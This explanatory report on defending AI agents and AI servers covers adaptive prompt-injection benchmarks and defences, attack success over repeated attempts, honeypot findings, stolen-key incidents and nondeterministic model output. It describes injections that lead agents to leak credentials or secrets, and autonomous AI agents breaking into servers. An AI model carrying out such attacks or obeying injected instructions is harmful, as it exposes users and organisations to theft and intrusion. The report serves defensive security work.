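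He and colleagues also built their own defence, which trains the model to check whether each action follows from the user's request. Adaptive attacks succeeded against it in 2.9% of cases on Qwen3-4B and 3.8% on Llama-3.1-8B. The most effective attack on Qwen3-4B succeeded in three of 40 cases (95% Wilson interval: 3% to 20%). The same researchers designed both the defence and the test, so others still need to try to break the defence.

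### AutoDojo

In its main test, *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared one fixed, handwritten attack with an adaptive attacker on the same 389 AgentDojo cases, using ten defences on five models. The adaptive attacker did not know which defence was present, saw only how often each injection worked, and had six rounds of revision for each target. The difference in results therefore combines the effect of adapting with the effect of having more attempts.

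The table shows results for eight set-ups on GPT-4o-mini. The second column gives the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Defence | Useful tasks completed | Fixed attack success | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| PIGuard (removes suspicious sentences) | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI (removes suspicious sentences) | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
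| DataFilter (a language model removes injected instructions) | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT (checks actions against a plan) | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Progent (restricts tools according to the user's request) | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| ROPE (blocks sensitive values from untrusted data) | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL (plans from the user's request alone and checks where values came from) | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

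PIGuard and CaMeL stopped every fixed attack, but only CaMeL stopped the adaptive ones. Both made the agent much less useful. PIGuard removed harmless text that the agent needed, and an agent with CaMeL completed only about a quarter of its tasks. Progent and ROPE offered a better compromise between security and usefulness on this benchmark, though Ma and several colleagues also developed ROPE. On a second benchmark with more open-ended tasks, Progent cut the share of useful tasks that GPT-4o-mini completed from 46.7% to 6.7%, while ROPE cut it only to 43.3%.

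Newer models were more resistant, but PIGuard still did not match its perfect score on the fixed attack. With PIGuard in place, adaptive attacks succeeded 5.1% of the time on GPT-5.4-mini and 8.2% of the time on DeepSeek-v4-Pro. Ma and colleagues ran each test once and gave no confidence intervals, so differences of one or two percentage points between defences may be due to chance.

A low score against fixed attacks may also have nothing to do with the defence. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attack succeeded in only 0.3% of cases with no defence, or about one case in 389. Even a defence that did nothing would therefore score close to zero, and Ma and colleagues call such a score "cheaply earned". PIGuard lowered the rate to 0.0%, but it also reduced the useful tasks completed from 70% to 47%. An operator needs the undefended model's score to see that this was a bad trade.

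The success rate of attacks also depends on the mixture of tasks. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, adaptive attacks succeeded 54% of the time when the user let a document decide what the agent should do, for example by asking it to carry out everything on a to-do list. The rate was 17% when the user specified the whole action. The first figure comes from only 24 cases, but it suggests that a company whose staff often delegate in this way should not rely on an average from more precise requests.

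### Defences that adaptive attackers failed to beat

Without a defence, AutoDojo's adaptive attacker did worse than the fixed attack. Ma and colleagues required every reported injection to be new, so the adaptive attacker could not reuse the fixed attack. Because a real attacker is free to reuse it, the higher score is the better estimate of what a real attacker could achieve.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar result for Progent. Over three runs, the average success rate was 4.2% for the standard attack and 2.6% for the adaptive one. The adaptive attack used a single handwritten template, so its lower rate is probably due to a weak attacker. The paper describes its evidence as suggestive. AutoDojo's different attacker also did no better than the fixed attack against Progent on GPT-4o-mini, so the two tests together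 are stronger evidence than either alone.

Longer attacks can reveal weaknesses that these tests miss. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups with a program that tried to extract secrets the researchers had given the model. The program revised its attacks over hundreds of rounds and made more than 20,000 in total. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. An output filter in ordinary application code prevented any leaks in 15,000 attacks. Protecting secrets may be easier for a filter than other tasks, because the operator knows in advance what must not leave the system.

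### Whether test attackers are too strong

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, achieved attack success rates above 90% against most of 12 published defences. They assumed the attacker had plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break.

Critics can object that few real attackers have such advantages. Someone who hides an injection in an email may never learn why it failed, and sending thousands of versions would probably attract attention. Ma and colleagues similarly note that some of the attackers in the earlier study received advice from human experts and saw the defence's internal scores, so its results show only what can be broken in principle.

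However, AutoDojo's own results show that a much weaker attacker can still do damage. With very little feedback, its attacker raised the success rate against PIGuard from zero to 28.0%. When the researchers also supplied the reasons for each failure and PIGuard's scores, the rate fell to 23.4%. The revised injections were better at passing the filter but worse at influencing the model. Success rose only modestly with extra rounds, from 26.0% after two to 30.8% after 12. Limiting feedback and attempts would therefore have done little to improve this defence.

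The attacker's skill mattered more. Ma and colleagues gave four earlier adaptive methods the same number of attempts, and the best succeeded against PIGuard 18.1% of the time.

A broader reply to the objection is that testers should score a defence by the effort needed to defeat it. A generous limit on attempts is then no longer unrealistic, because testers can report how success grew with the number of attempts, and operators can read the result at the limit that suits their own attackers. In the test with embedded secrets, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed all of them within ten rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took more rounds but eventually revealed them all too. The final scores are identical, but the difference in effort could matter to an operator who would notice an attack after 20 rounds.

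The effort an attack takes is difficult to measure fairly. Successful adaptive attacks on He and colleagues' defence needed a median of 19 rounds on Qwen3-4B, compared with 11 for MetaSecAlign, the defence based on extra training. These medians leave out attacks that never succeeded, and what counts as a round differs between attack methods.

An attacker may also need to make the effort only once. AutoDojo scores each injection on several different user requests, because a real attacker would want one text to work on many people. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), attackers benefited from updating a record of strategies between cases. The effort spent in a test is therefore closer to the effort needed for a first success than to the effort needed for each victim.

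### Success and the number of attempts

If each attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be:

S(k) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 2%, this gives 18% for ten attempts and 87% for 100. Published results also rise with the number of attempts, though usually more slowly. The table draws on The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a VentureBeat article, *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026), and the agent-swarm study.

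| Model and test | One attempt | More attempts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10, 63% in 100 | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer, with safeguards | – | 57.1% in 200 | VentureBeat |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, fixed attack set | 3.1% | 20.0% in 15 | Schneier |
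| Claude Opus 5, same attack set | – | 2.0% in 15 | Schneier |
| Gemini 4 Argon, adaptive attacker | – | 13% in 150, 34% at the largest limit | *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* |

For Claude Opus 4.5, the formula predicts 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The reported figures are 34% and 63%. One likely reason is that some cases are much harder than others. Attacks succeed early on the easy cases, so later attempts are mainly on the hard ones. Attempts may also resemble one another, so that after one fails, the next is more likely to fail too. Testers therefore can't calculate the result for 100 attempts from the result for one.

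A low attack success rate after many attempts may still rise if the attacker keeps trying. Gemini 4 Argon was the most robust model in its study, but attacks on it succeeded more than twice as often at the largest attempt limit as at 150 attempts. Another AI assistant withstood 6,000 attempts, but Willison (2026) similarly cautions that this does not guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would fail.

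The setting can matter as much as the number of attempts. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. VentureBeat later reported that an adaptive attacker succeeded against the newer Claude Opus 4.8 in 7.03% of single attempts at coding tasks, or 2.09% with safeguards. The tests may have used different attackers and tasks, so these results don't prove that the newer model is weaker.

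Results for GPT-5.6 Sol vary even more. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives a success rate of about 0.05% for direct attacks by OpenAI's automated attacker, and 3.77% in tests with instructions hidden in emails, files and other material. The table's 20.0% is for the same model with 15 attempts. None of these figures is the probability of a real breach.

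### Rate limits and account bans

A rate limit slows an attacker down. At 20 attempts a day per account, an attacker with one account would need about 25 days to make the 506 attempts that LLMail-Inject teams averaged before beating the LLM judge. An attacker with 25 accounts could make them in about a day, so testers need to report the number of accounts as well as attempts.

Account bans make failed attempts costly, provided that the defence detects them. Let s be the chance that an attempt succeeds and d the chance that a failed attempt leads to a ban before the next one. Each attempt then ends in success, a ban or another try, so the chance that an account succeeds before it is lost is:

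s / (s + (1 − s)d)

Suppose that 2% of attempts succeed. With no bans, a patient attacker will eventually get through. If 10% of failed attempts lead to a ban, each account has about a 17% chance of succeeding before it is banned, and the attacker needs four accounts for a better-than-even chance. If half of failed attempts lead to a ban, the chance per account falls to about 4% and the attacker needs 18 accounts. A detector that misses half of all failed attempts can therefore still greatly increase the number of accounts an attacker needs. The calculation assumes that the attacker learns nothing from one account that helps with the next, so it probably overstates how much bans help against an adaptive attacker.

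A rule that bans accounts after a single alert will also sometimes ban harmless customers. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) considers attackers who spread their requests over accounts that the operator cannot connect. It concludes that as retries increase, even an ideal defender cannot keep both attack success and wrongful refusals low.

These controls suit jailbreaks and other attacks that someone sends from their own account. They help much less against the injections that He, Ma and their colleagues studied. In those attacks, an employee's assistant fetches the attacker's email or web page through the employee's account, so a ban would punish the employee. The company could instead block the sender or website, but only if its alerts record where the text came from. The attacker could also practise on their own copy of the same product, where the company would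 see none of the failures. For these attacks, it is safer to plan for the success rate after many attempts.

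## What honeypots and incident reports show

A simulated attacker is only as realistic as its designers make it. Evidence about real attackers comes from incident reports and from honeypots, decoy systems that researchers put online to record what attackers do.

### How a decoy AI server works

A decoy AI server answers requests like a real one but holds nothing of value. A simple decoy imitates a few of a product's replies, such as its version number, its list of models and a plausible answer to a short question. A more elaborate one runs the real software, perhaps with a known flaw, and contains dummy credentials so that researchers can see whether anyone steals them.

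A honeypot's design affects what researchers can observe. mbgsec's *What GreyNoise Learned from Deploying MCP Honeypots* (2025) describes three decoy servers built by the security company GreyNoise. They imitated servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to tools. One was open to anyone and recorded general scanning. Another required an API key and recorded attempts to get past that requirement. The third imitated a developer's machine with a key left in plain view, to see whether anyone would use it.

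A decoy typically records the time, path and text of each request, the sender's address, and any commands or files that follow. It may also record a fingerprint of the sender's software, based on details such as how it arranges request headers. The fingerprint can link requests from many addresses to one tool.

A decoy has no legitimate users, so researchers can treat almost everything it receives as suspicious. This saves them much of the work of labelling events, but it also means they can't use a decoy to measure how often a detector would raise false alerts on ordinary traffic.

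Zenity Labs spread the decoys described in *What You Don’t Know Can Hurt You* over several cloud providers and regions because an attacker who appears everywhere is probably scanning the whole internet, while one who appears in a single place may have chosen the target. The decoys also had to be convincing without being dangerous. Attackers learn little from a decoy that refuses everything and soon leave, but they may use a permissive one against other people. Some attackers tried to run their own hacking agents on the decoys' model endpoints, and one of those agents was aimed at a live website.

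### The main deployments

Several security companies have published results from decoys that imitate AI systems. GreyNoise ran Ollama decoys, and Zenity Labs ran decoys of four products. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* covers a wider range of software. Techzine reports on Pillar Security's decoys. Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026) reports on MadPot, the decoy network of Amazon's cloud business, AWS.

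| Operator | Period | Software imitated | What the decoys recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GreyNoise | October 2025 to January 2026 | Ollama | 91,403 sessions |
| Pillar Security | December 2025 to January 2026 | LLM and MCP endpoints | 35,000 sessions, or 972 a day |
| Zenity Labs | 22 February to 3 June 2026 | Ollama, LiteLLM, LangServe, OpenClaw | About 91,000 reconnaissance requests from more than 1,400 addresses |
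| Wiz | 90 days, published August 2026 | LiteLLM, Flowise, LangChain, Langflow, ChromaDB, Ollama and others | Three patterns of attack, without session counts |
| AWS | 12 months, published December 2026 | Many kinds of software, including AI servers | 6.2 million attempts to exploit known AI flaws in the third quarter of 2026 |

These totals are not comparable. GreyNoise describes all its sessions as attacks, including those in which someone only typed "hi". Zenity Labs counts such requests as reconnaissance, and Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* gives a separate figure of nearly 10,000 attack attempts. If the two Zenity figures cover similar periods, counting reconnaissance as an attack would make Zenity's attack total about ten times as large.

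A few senders can also account for most of the recorded sessions. Two addresses made 80,469 of GreyNoise's sessions, or 88%, in eleven days. The remaining 10,934 sessions average about 90 a day over the four months. Pillar Security's decoys were online during part of the same period and may have recorded some of the same attackers, so the sum of the two totals is not a count of separate attacks.

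According to AWS, attempts to exploit known flaws in widely used AI software grew from about 680,000 in the first quarter of 2026 to 6.2 million in the third, while attempts against other technology grew by about 80%. Adding more AI decoys can explain part of such a rise, so the number of attempts per decoy would be a better measure of attackers' interest.

All five companies sell security products or services, which gives them a reason to stress the danger, but some of their findings make the danger look smaller. GreyNoise concluded that one of the two campaigns it observed, which tried to make servers contact outside addresses, probably came from security researchers or people seeking rewards for reporting flaws. Its MCP decoys recorded no attacks specific to MCP.

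That second result soon went out of date. In August 2026, according to Infobae, someone tried to load false tool descriptions onto one of AWS's MCP decoys. The descriptions contained instructions for an AI agent to send credentials to an outside server. The intruder never registered them on the decoy and no agent used them, so AWS recorded an attempt at prompt injection but no evidence of whether it would have worked.

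Wiz saw attackers exploit flaws in LiteLLM's MCP functions, in one case to install a cryptocurrency miner. The attackers' program returned a normal reply, so LiteLLM reported a successful connection test. The program then deleted most of its files. A detector that relied on error messages or disk scans could have missed the attack. Wiz recommends watching which programs the server starts, because a gateway that suddenly opens a command shell is suspicious however the attacker got in.

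### Questions that contain no exploit

Much of the traffic that GreyNoise and Zenity Labs recorded contained nothing harmful. Starting on 28 December 2025, the two busiest addresses in GreyNoise's study probed more than 73 model endpoints with short messages in both OpenAI and Google request formats. The table shows the study's most common messages.

| Message | Occurrences |
|---|---|
| "hi" | 32,716 |
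| How many states are there in the United States? | 27,778 |
| The same question, followed by questions about the date and the model | 17,979 |
| An empty message | 8,073 |
| A question about how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry" | 2,024 |

The occurrences total 88,570, about 8,000 more than the number of sessions from the two addresses. Either some sessions contained several messages or the list includes other senders, so a reader can't tell how many times each address asked each question.

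A reply to any of these messages shows that a model is running and that the sender does not need a valid key. The wording of the reply may also identify the model. Bob Rudis of GreyNoise said in IT Brew's *Cyberattackers taking inventory of exposed LLMs* (2026) that early language models had particular trouble with the question about states, so their answers help to distinguish them. Didier Stevens, a volunteer at the security training organisation SANS Institute, saw the same question in many requests and thought the senders were looking for open models to use, not necessarily to exploit.

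*Researchers Find 175,000 Publicly Exposed Ollama AI Servers Across 130 Countries* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Pillar Security traced a criminal operation that scanned for open endpoints, tested the quality of their answers and sold access at a discount. The endpoints' owners would pay for the buyers' requests. An owner who noticed the scanning could close the endpoint before access to it went on sale.

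### Detecting reconnaissance by volume, source and repetition

A question about American geography contains nothing that a filter reading one message at a time should flag. The number, source and repetition of requests are better evidence of an attack, though each can fail.

The busiest address in GreyNoise's study opened 49,955 sessions in eleven days, or about 16 every five minutes if evenly spaced. Splunk's rules for Ollama raise an alert only when one sender makes more than 120 requests in five minutes, so they would have missed this address unless its requests came in bursts or each session contained many requests. GreyNoise's figure also covers all its decoys, so the owner of one server would have seen fewer sessions.

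Some reconnaissance involves much less traffic from each address. In Zenity Labs' study, about 1,000 addresses requested lists of available models about 31,000 times in 102 days, an average of about one request per address every three days across all the decoys. A volume limit low enough to catch a typical sender would also catch ordinary programs that check which models are available.

The sender's history can help detect an attack. GreyNoise had already seen the two busiest addresses in its data try to exploit more than 200 other vulnerabilities, so a company that blocked known scanners could have stopped them at their first message, "hi". Zenity Labs found that several security services had flagged nine of the ten busiest addresses in its own data as suspicious or malicious. It treats this as evidence of a malicious campaign, but some services may have flagged the addresses because of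 the same scanning. In that case, the flags confirm that the senders were active but are weak evidence of their intentions.

Repeated wording is easy to match with a detection rule. GreyNoise advises operators to set alerts for the questions about states and strawberries, which employees rarely ask. Ordinary Ollama logs usually omit prompt text, though, so the owner of an open server would first have to record it. Attackers can also easily replace a published question with another.

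A greeting is harder to use as a signature because employees greet chatbots too. If one in 1,000 requests at the company's gateway were a bare greeting, a rule that flagged every greeting would raise about 1,000 false alerts a day. The rule becomes more useful if it also requires the same sender to greet several models. In Zenity Labs' study, one address sent "Hi" 2,619 times to each of the eight models on the Ollama decoys. Another sent "hello" to 31 models on the LiteLLM decoy while trying 40 keys. The two senders made about 44,000 requests in total, and a rule that counted models per sender would need only a few of those requests to flag them both.

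### Stolen keys in real incidents

Incident reports can cover more of an attack than a honeypot can, because a honeypot has only so much to steal. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that at least 14 platforms for building and hosting AI applications disclosed security incidents between October and early November 2026. Wiz traced what happened to two customers' keys.

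In both cases, the first unauthorised use came within 30 minutes of the theft. It was a single request from a home internet address that was testing several organisations' keys at once. Attackers then made between 14 and 120 calls a day with one company's key. On the fourth day, they made about 800,000 calls in 30 hours to Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, and about 90% succeeded. The other key went unused for longer, but after seven days one address made about 1.7 million calls with it in 13 hours. More than a million succeeded even though the key had restrictions. At list prices, the two companies lost more than $100,000 in total.

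A daily spending limit would have caught the large bursts, but only after some of the money was gone. The earlier calls were too few to stand out by volume. An alert on the first use of a key from an unfamiliar address could have given the first company about three days to replace the key. This alert works best for keys that only a company's own servers use, because employees who travel or work from home often connect from new addresses.

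A single address that suddenly uses the keys of several unrelated organisations is strong evidence of theft. The model provider could have seen this pattern, but neither company could, because each saw only one request. The same version of the same program also examined both keys before the large bursts, which someone would notice only by comparing the two cases.

A gateway is an especially valuable target because it may hold keys for several model providers. Microsoft (2026) investigated an intrusion into a LiteLLM gateway in which the attacker could run commands close to such keys. Microsoft had high confidence that the attacker had probably entered through the gateway's exposed interface, and it listed publicly known flaws that would have allowed this. Even a full investigation may therefore leave doubt about which flaw a signature should cover.

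Incident reports are also seriously biased, because they include only intrusions that somebody noticed. A thief who made a steady 50 calls a day might not appear in any report.

### The LMDeploy flaw and the time available for a signature

LMDeploy is an inference server from Shanghai AI Laboratory for models that process text and images. Versions before 0.12.3 had a server-side request forgery flaw, CVE-2026-33626, which let a user make the server send requests to addresses on its private network. An outsider could use it to look for internal services and possibly obtain the server's cloud credentials.

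Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) describes how quickly an attacker exploited that flaw in LMDeploy. Sysdig, a security company, set up a decoy with a vulnerable copy of LMDeploy shortly after the flaw appeared on the main advisory page of GitHub, which hosts LMDeploy's code. The first attack reached the decoy at 03:35 UTC on 22 April 2026. How much time defenders had depends on which announcement they were watching.

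| Announcement | Time (UTC) | Time until the first observed attack |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory in LMDeploy's own repository | 18 April, 15:09 | 84 hours 26 minutes |
| Entry created in the US National Vulnerability Database | 20 April, 21:16 | 30 hours 19 minutes |
| Advisory on GitHub's main page | 21 April, 15:04 | 12 hours 31 minutes |

Sysdig measures from the last of these because there is no simple way to search the advisories in individual repositories. A company that knew it ran LMDeploy could have followed that repository and seen the advisory three days earlier. A company that did not know which inference servers its staff had installed would have had to rely on the main page, and might not have recognised the name there.

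The hour of publication also affected how much working time security teams had before the attack. The main advisory appeared at 17:04 Berlin time, and the attack came at 05:35 the next morning. A team working nine to five would have had no working time in between if it was in Germany, and about six hours if it was in New York.

If the company has staff on duty all night and its software checks for new advisories once an hour, at least 11.5 hours remain to write, test and deploy a signature. Nobody had published an attack to test the signature against, so the engineer would have to build one from the advisory and try it on an isolated vulnerable server. The attacker probably had to do much the same work. Sysdig says the advisory was detailed enough to build an attack from, and suggests that language models now make this faster.

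The engineer must also check for false alerts. If the company will accept at most ten a day from 1,000,000 requests, the false-positive rate can be no higher than 1 in 100,000. By the rule of three, confirming this takes about 300,000 harmless requests without a false alert. Collecting them from live traffic would take about seven hours, leaving a little over four for everything else. Replaying stored requests could take minutes if the company had kept them in enough detail, so having stored traffic would save more time than having a faster engineer.

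The figure of twelve and a half hours comes from one observation, so it can't be treated as typical. It is also an upper limit on the time to the first attack, because someone may have attacked another server earlier without Sysdig seeing it. Attackers moved quickly in other cases too. Attempts to exploit a LiteLLM flaw disclosed on 10 April reached Zenity's decoys within days, and Zenity Labs saw some newly published flaws exploited within a day.

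The attack consisted of ten requests over eight minutes. A log search that runs once an hour, as Splunk's Ollama rules do, would probably have reported it after it was over. Even a perfect signature would have limited the damage only if it had blocked requests or raised an alert immediately.

A detection rule based on the server's behaviour needs no signature for the particular flaw, so it could have been ready before the advisory. Sysdig sells rules that fire when a program contacts the cloud service that hands out credentials, and it says the attacker's first request would have triggered one on a real server. Such a rule may raise false alerts if the inference server legitimately uses the same service, for example to reach its model storage. Sysdig did not report a test on a busy production server, so the rule's false-positive rate is unknown.

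Defenders sometimes have no advisory from which to write a signature. Mynavi News' *AIエージェントが約11分で未知の脆弱性を発見・悪用、AWSが攻撃の実態を報告* (2026) describes an attack that AWS identified in September 2026 on a university server running MONAI Label, an AI application for medical images. An AI agent found a flaw and used it to write a file to the server about 11 minutes after it began examining the application's interface. The agent later took full control of the machine. AWS thinks the flaw was very likely unknown before the attack. MONAI Label's developers published an advisory on 18 November, at least seven weeks after the attack, and a corrected version four days later. Before the advisory, a scanner that compared version numbers with known flaws would not have reported this one.

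The same attacker's agents were easier to notice on another university's server, where they tried more than 30,000 credential combinations in over six hours. Any working limit on failed logins should detect that, even if the defender has never seen the software before.

### Signs of outside access on open Ollama servers

The best evidence of how long intrusions go unnoticed comes from real servers. Cornelißen (2026), in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*, reports that the security company Rapid7 scanned the model lists of 7,675 open Ollama servers on 10 November 2026 and found signs of outside access on 4,209 of them (54.8%). Anyone who can reach an open Ollama server can add models to it, and the names of those models then appear in the list.

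| Sign in the model list | Servers |
|---|---|
| Names that appear to mark a server as checked, some containing its own address | 3,091 |
| Models loaded from a bare numerical address | 1,817 |
| Models loaded through free tunnels or temporary storage services | 1,721 |
| The names of three well-known commercial models together, probably on renamed small models | 1,190 |
| Encoded paths to files, such as password files | 55 |

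The rows add up to 7,874 because many servers had more than one sign. Some signs are stronger evidence than others. An owner is unlikely to have created a list entry containing the server's own address, but might load a model from a numerical address or rename one for convenience. Researchers may also have left some of the signs. The 54.8% is therefore the share of servers with suspicious entries, not necessarily the share with intruders.

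The true share could also be higher, because intruders can delete their entries and someone who only used an existing model would leave none. Rapid7 did not send questions to the models, so it could not tell whether strangers were running them at the owner's expense. The paths on the 55 servers show which files attackers tried to read, but they don't prove that anyone succeeded.

Some of the marks dated from June and were still there in November, so for about five months the servers' owners either did not notice them or did not remove them. Most of these owners probably had no monitoring, so this is weak evidence about companies with a gateway and a security team. A simple nightly check could catch such entries without an attack signature. The owner would compare the server's model list with the models that staff installed and investigate any other name.

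Rapid7's total is much smaller than some others. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) counted 12,269 open servers in February, and the security companies SentinelOne and Censys counted 175,000 unique hosts in 130 countries. The 54.8% figure covers the servers that answered Rapid7 on one day and may not hold for those in the other counts.

### What decoys can't measure

Decoys mainly attract people who attack whatever they find. An attacker who wants one company's files will study that company, perhaps write to its staff, and never touch a decoy elsewhere on the internet. Decoy results are therefore a good guide to the scanning and opportunistic attacks that every exposed server faces, but a poor guide to a patient attack on a particular business.

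Some attackers also avoid decoys. The Hacker News' *New NadMesh Botnet Hunts Exposed AI Services for Cloud Keys* (2026) describes a network of infected machines that searches for AI services. If a target accepts ten attempts to install the attacker's program and none produces a result, the network lists it as a suspected honeypot. A decoy that only imitates replies would record the first attempts but miss whatever came later. The operator's interest in AI was much clearer from its target list than from its attacks. Docker and Jenkins, two general tools for running and building software, accounted for more than half of the observed exploit traffic, while attempts to run commands through MCP made up less than 0.78%.

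Measures of speed also depend on definitions. Infobae reports that AWS's median time from the launch of a new sensor to the first AI exploit was 107 minutes in 2026, down from 19.5 hours in 2024. Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* (2026) describes the same figure as the time to first contact, which may be a harmless scan. AWS reports scans and break-in attempts separately for its decoys in general. Scanners found a new decoy within about 90 seconds, and attempts to break in began three minutes later on average.

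Attack counts from decoys don't give the miss rate of a defended system. Suppose decoys around the world record 1,000 attacks in a week and a company's detectors flag ten. The company can't conclude that it missed 990, because its firewall may have blocked some and others may never have been sent to it. Decoys also usually have no filter or alert system in front of them, so their records don't show how often such defences miss attacks.

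The company could get closer to a miss rate by placing a decoy behind its own gateway and monitoring tools. The share of hostile requests that reached the decoy without raising an alert would be the miss rate for attacks that got past the gateway. That rate would cover only attackers who found the decoy and believed it was real. None of the studies by GreyNoise, Zenity Labs or Wiz reports such a test.

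### From captured attacks to signatures and replay tests

AWS automatically turns what its honeypots record into signatures for the detection services it sells. According to Computertrends, the honeypots record nearly two billion interactions a day. AWS combines these with other data from its network and uses AI models to search for anomalies and new techniques. A signature for a technique seen on one honeypot can then protect servers that have not yet encountered it.

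A good signature uses something that the attacker is unlikely to change. In the campaign GreyNoise observed, which tried to make servers contact outside addresses, the attacks came from 62 senders in 27 countries, but 99% of the attacks shared one software fingerprint. GreyNoise thinks the tool was probably Nuclei, a public scanner that Bishop Fox's AIMap also uses. A company that blocked the fingerprint might therefore block its own security scans. Decoys can't reveal such false alerts, so an engineer has to test each new signature on the company's ordinary traffic before using it.

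Preparing a replay test from the same captures takes more work. The testers replace the attacker's addresses with ones they control, so that the replay does not contact a real criminal's server. They also remove any real credentials and replace malicious programs with harmless files that produce the same visible effect. They then run each attack on a vulnerable copy of the system to check that it works, because the decoy may have invented an answer that made the attacker continue, and later steps in the recording could fail on real software.

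The testers should group messages by campaign and count each campaign once, because duplicates are not independent cases. GreyNoise's 88,570 listed messages, for example, contain only five different texts, mostly from two senders.

Recordings can also be incomplete. Wiz saw attackers trick AI agents into running commands on its decoys, but it captured only the commands, not the prompts that caused them. It published an example of what such a prompt probably looked like, labelled as a reconstruction. A tester could replay the commands to check the server's monitoring, but replaying the reconstructed prompt against an input filter would test the filter on Wiz's wording instead of the attackers'.

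An attack by an AI agent is even harder to reproduce from a recording. On one of AWS's MCP decoys, an intruder took 94 actions in 12.7 minutes, tried five ways to remove data and changed its approach after each failure. Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026) adds that, within 348 milliseconds of reading an unfamiliar list of tools, it picked out the one that supplied credentials. AWS concluded with moderate confidence that the intruder was an autonomous agent. Replaying the recording against a company's defences would repeat the same 94 actions even if the first were blocked, whereas the agent would have tried something else.

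Replay sets also go out of date quickly. More than 70% of the AI exploits that AWS identified in 2026 were new to its data, and nearly half targeted flaws published that year. If each exploit counts once, a replay set of everything AWS had captured before 2026 would have included fewer than 30% of that year's exploits. A company that replays captured attacks therefore needs to add new ones at least as often as it updates its software, and to report results for the new ones separately.

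## Why model behaviour has no fixed signature

A signature needs something that stays the same from one attack to the next. The files and version numbers of a model-serving system provide this, but a model's behaviour often does not. The same request can produce different outputs, many wordings of a request can have the same effect, hostile use can look like ordinary use, and the model or its settings can change between tests.

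### Sampling temperature

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. At each step the model gives every possible next token a score, and the server converts the scores into probabilities. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes the choice of token as a weighted random draw, controlled by a setting called temperature. If zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of choosing that token is:

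P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Lowering the temperature makes a model more likely to pick the highest-scoring token, and raising it makes the other tokens more likely. Suppose an attack leaves the model with only two possible first tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that begins the answer the attacker wants. If the refusal token scores two points higher, the model complies 12% of the time at a temperature of 1, 27% at 2 and only 2% at 0.5. A tester who replayed this attack at 0.5 would greatly underestimate its success rate against a system that runs at 1.

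Because of random sampling, a fixed phrase that an output filter searches for may appear in one answer and not in the next. Similarly, the same recorded attack may succeed in one run of a replay test and fail in another. Sampling does not affect a scan of files, settings or version numbers, because the scan does not run the model.

### Different outputs at temperature zero

The same request often produces different answers even at temperature zero, where the server always picks the token with the highest score. This happens because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three digits of precision, 1,000 + 4 is rounded to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 is rounded to 1,010.

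The order in which the processor adds numbers depends mainly on how many requests the server is processing together, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). The processor splits long sums differently for different batch sizes. An identical batch gives identical results, but a user can't control how busy the server is, so the answers appear to vary at random.

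The AI company tested this by asking a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers shared the same first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". A signature matching "Queens, New York" at that point would have missed those eight, although all the answers meant much the same.

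In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) measured how often batching changes a token. They ran a small model on the same text alone and in a batch of 32. The top-scoring token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, or 0.19%. Running the text alone a second time changed nothing. All 62 changes came at steps where the two leading tokens had almost equal scores, so batching mostly matters when scores are that close. It would usually leave a firm refusal unchanged but might alter a borderline one.

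Small rates add up over a long answer. If each token had an independent 0.19% chance of changing, 43% of 300-token answers would change in at least one token. In a separate experiment with school mathematics problems, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that 53.8% of answers differed by at least one token between the two conditions. Extra training to widen the gap between the most likely tokens reduced this to 38.1%, but the model solved slightly fewer problems.

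A tester can also miss the variation by trying only one text length. For one small model, batching changed the relative scores of the leading tokens at about 54% of steps with a 256-token text, but at none with a 512-token text. A tester who tried only the longer text might conclude that the server always gives the same answer.

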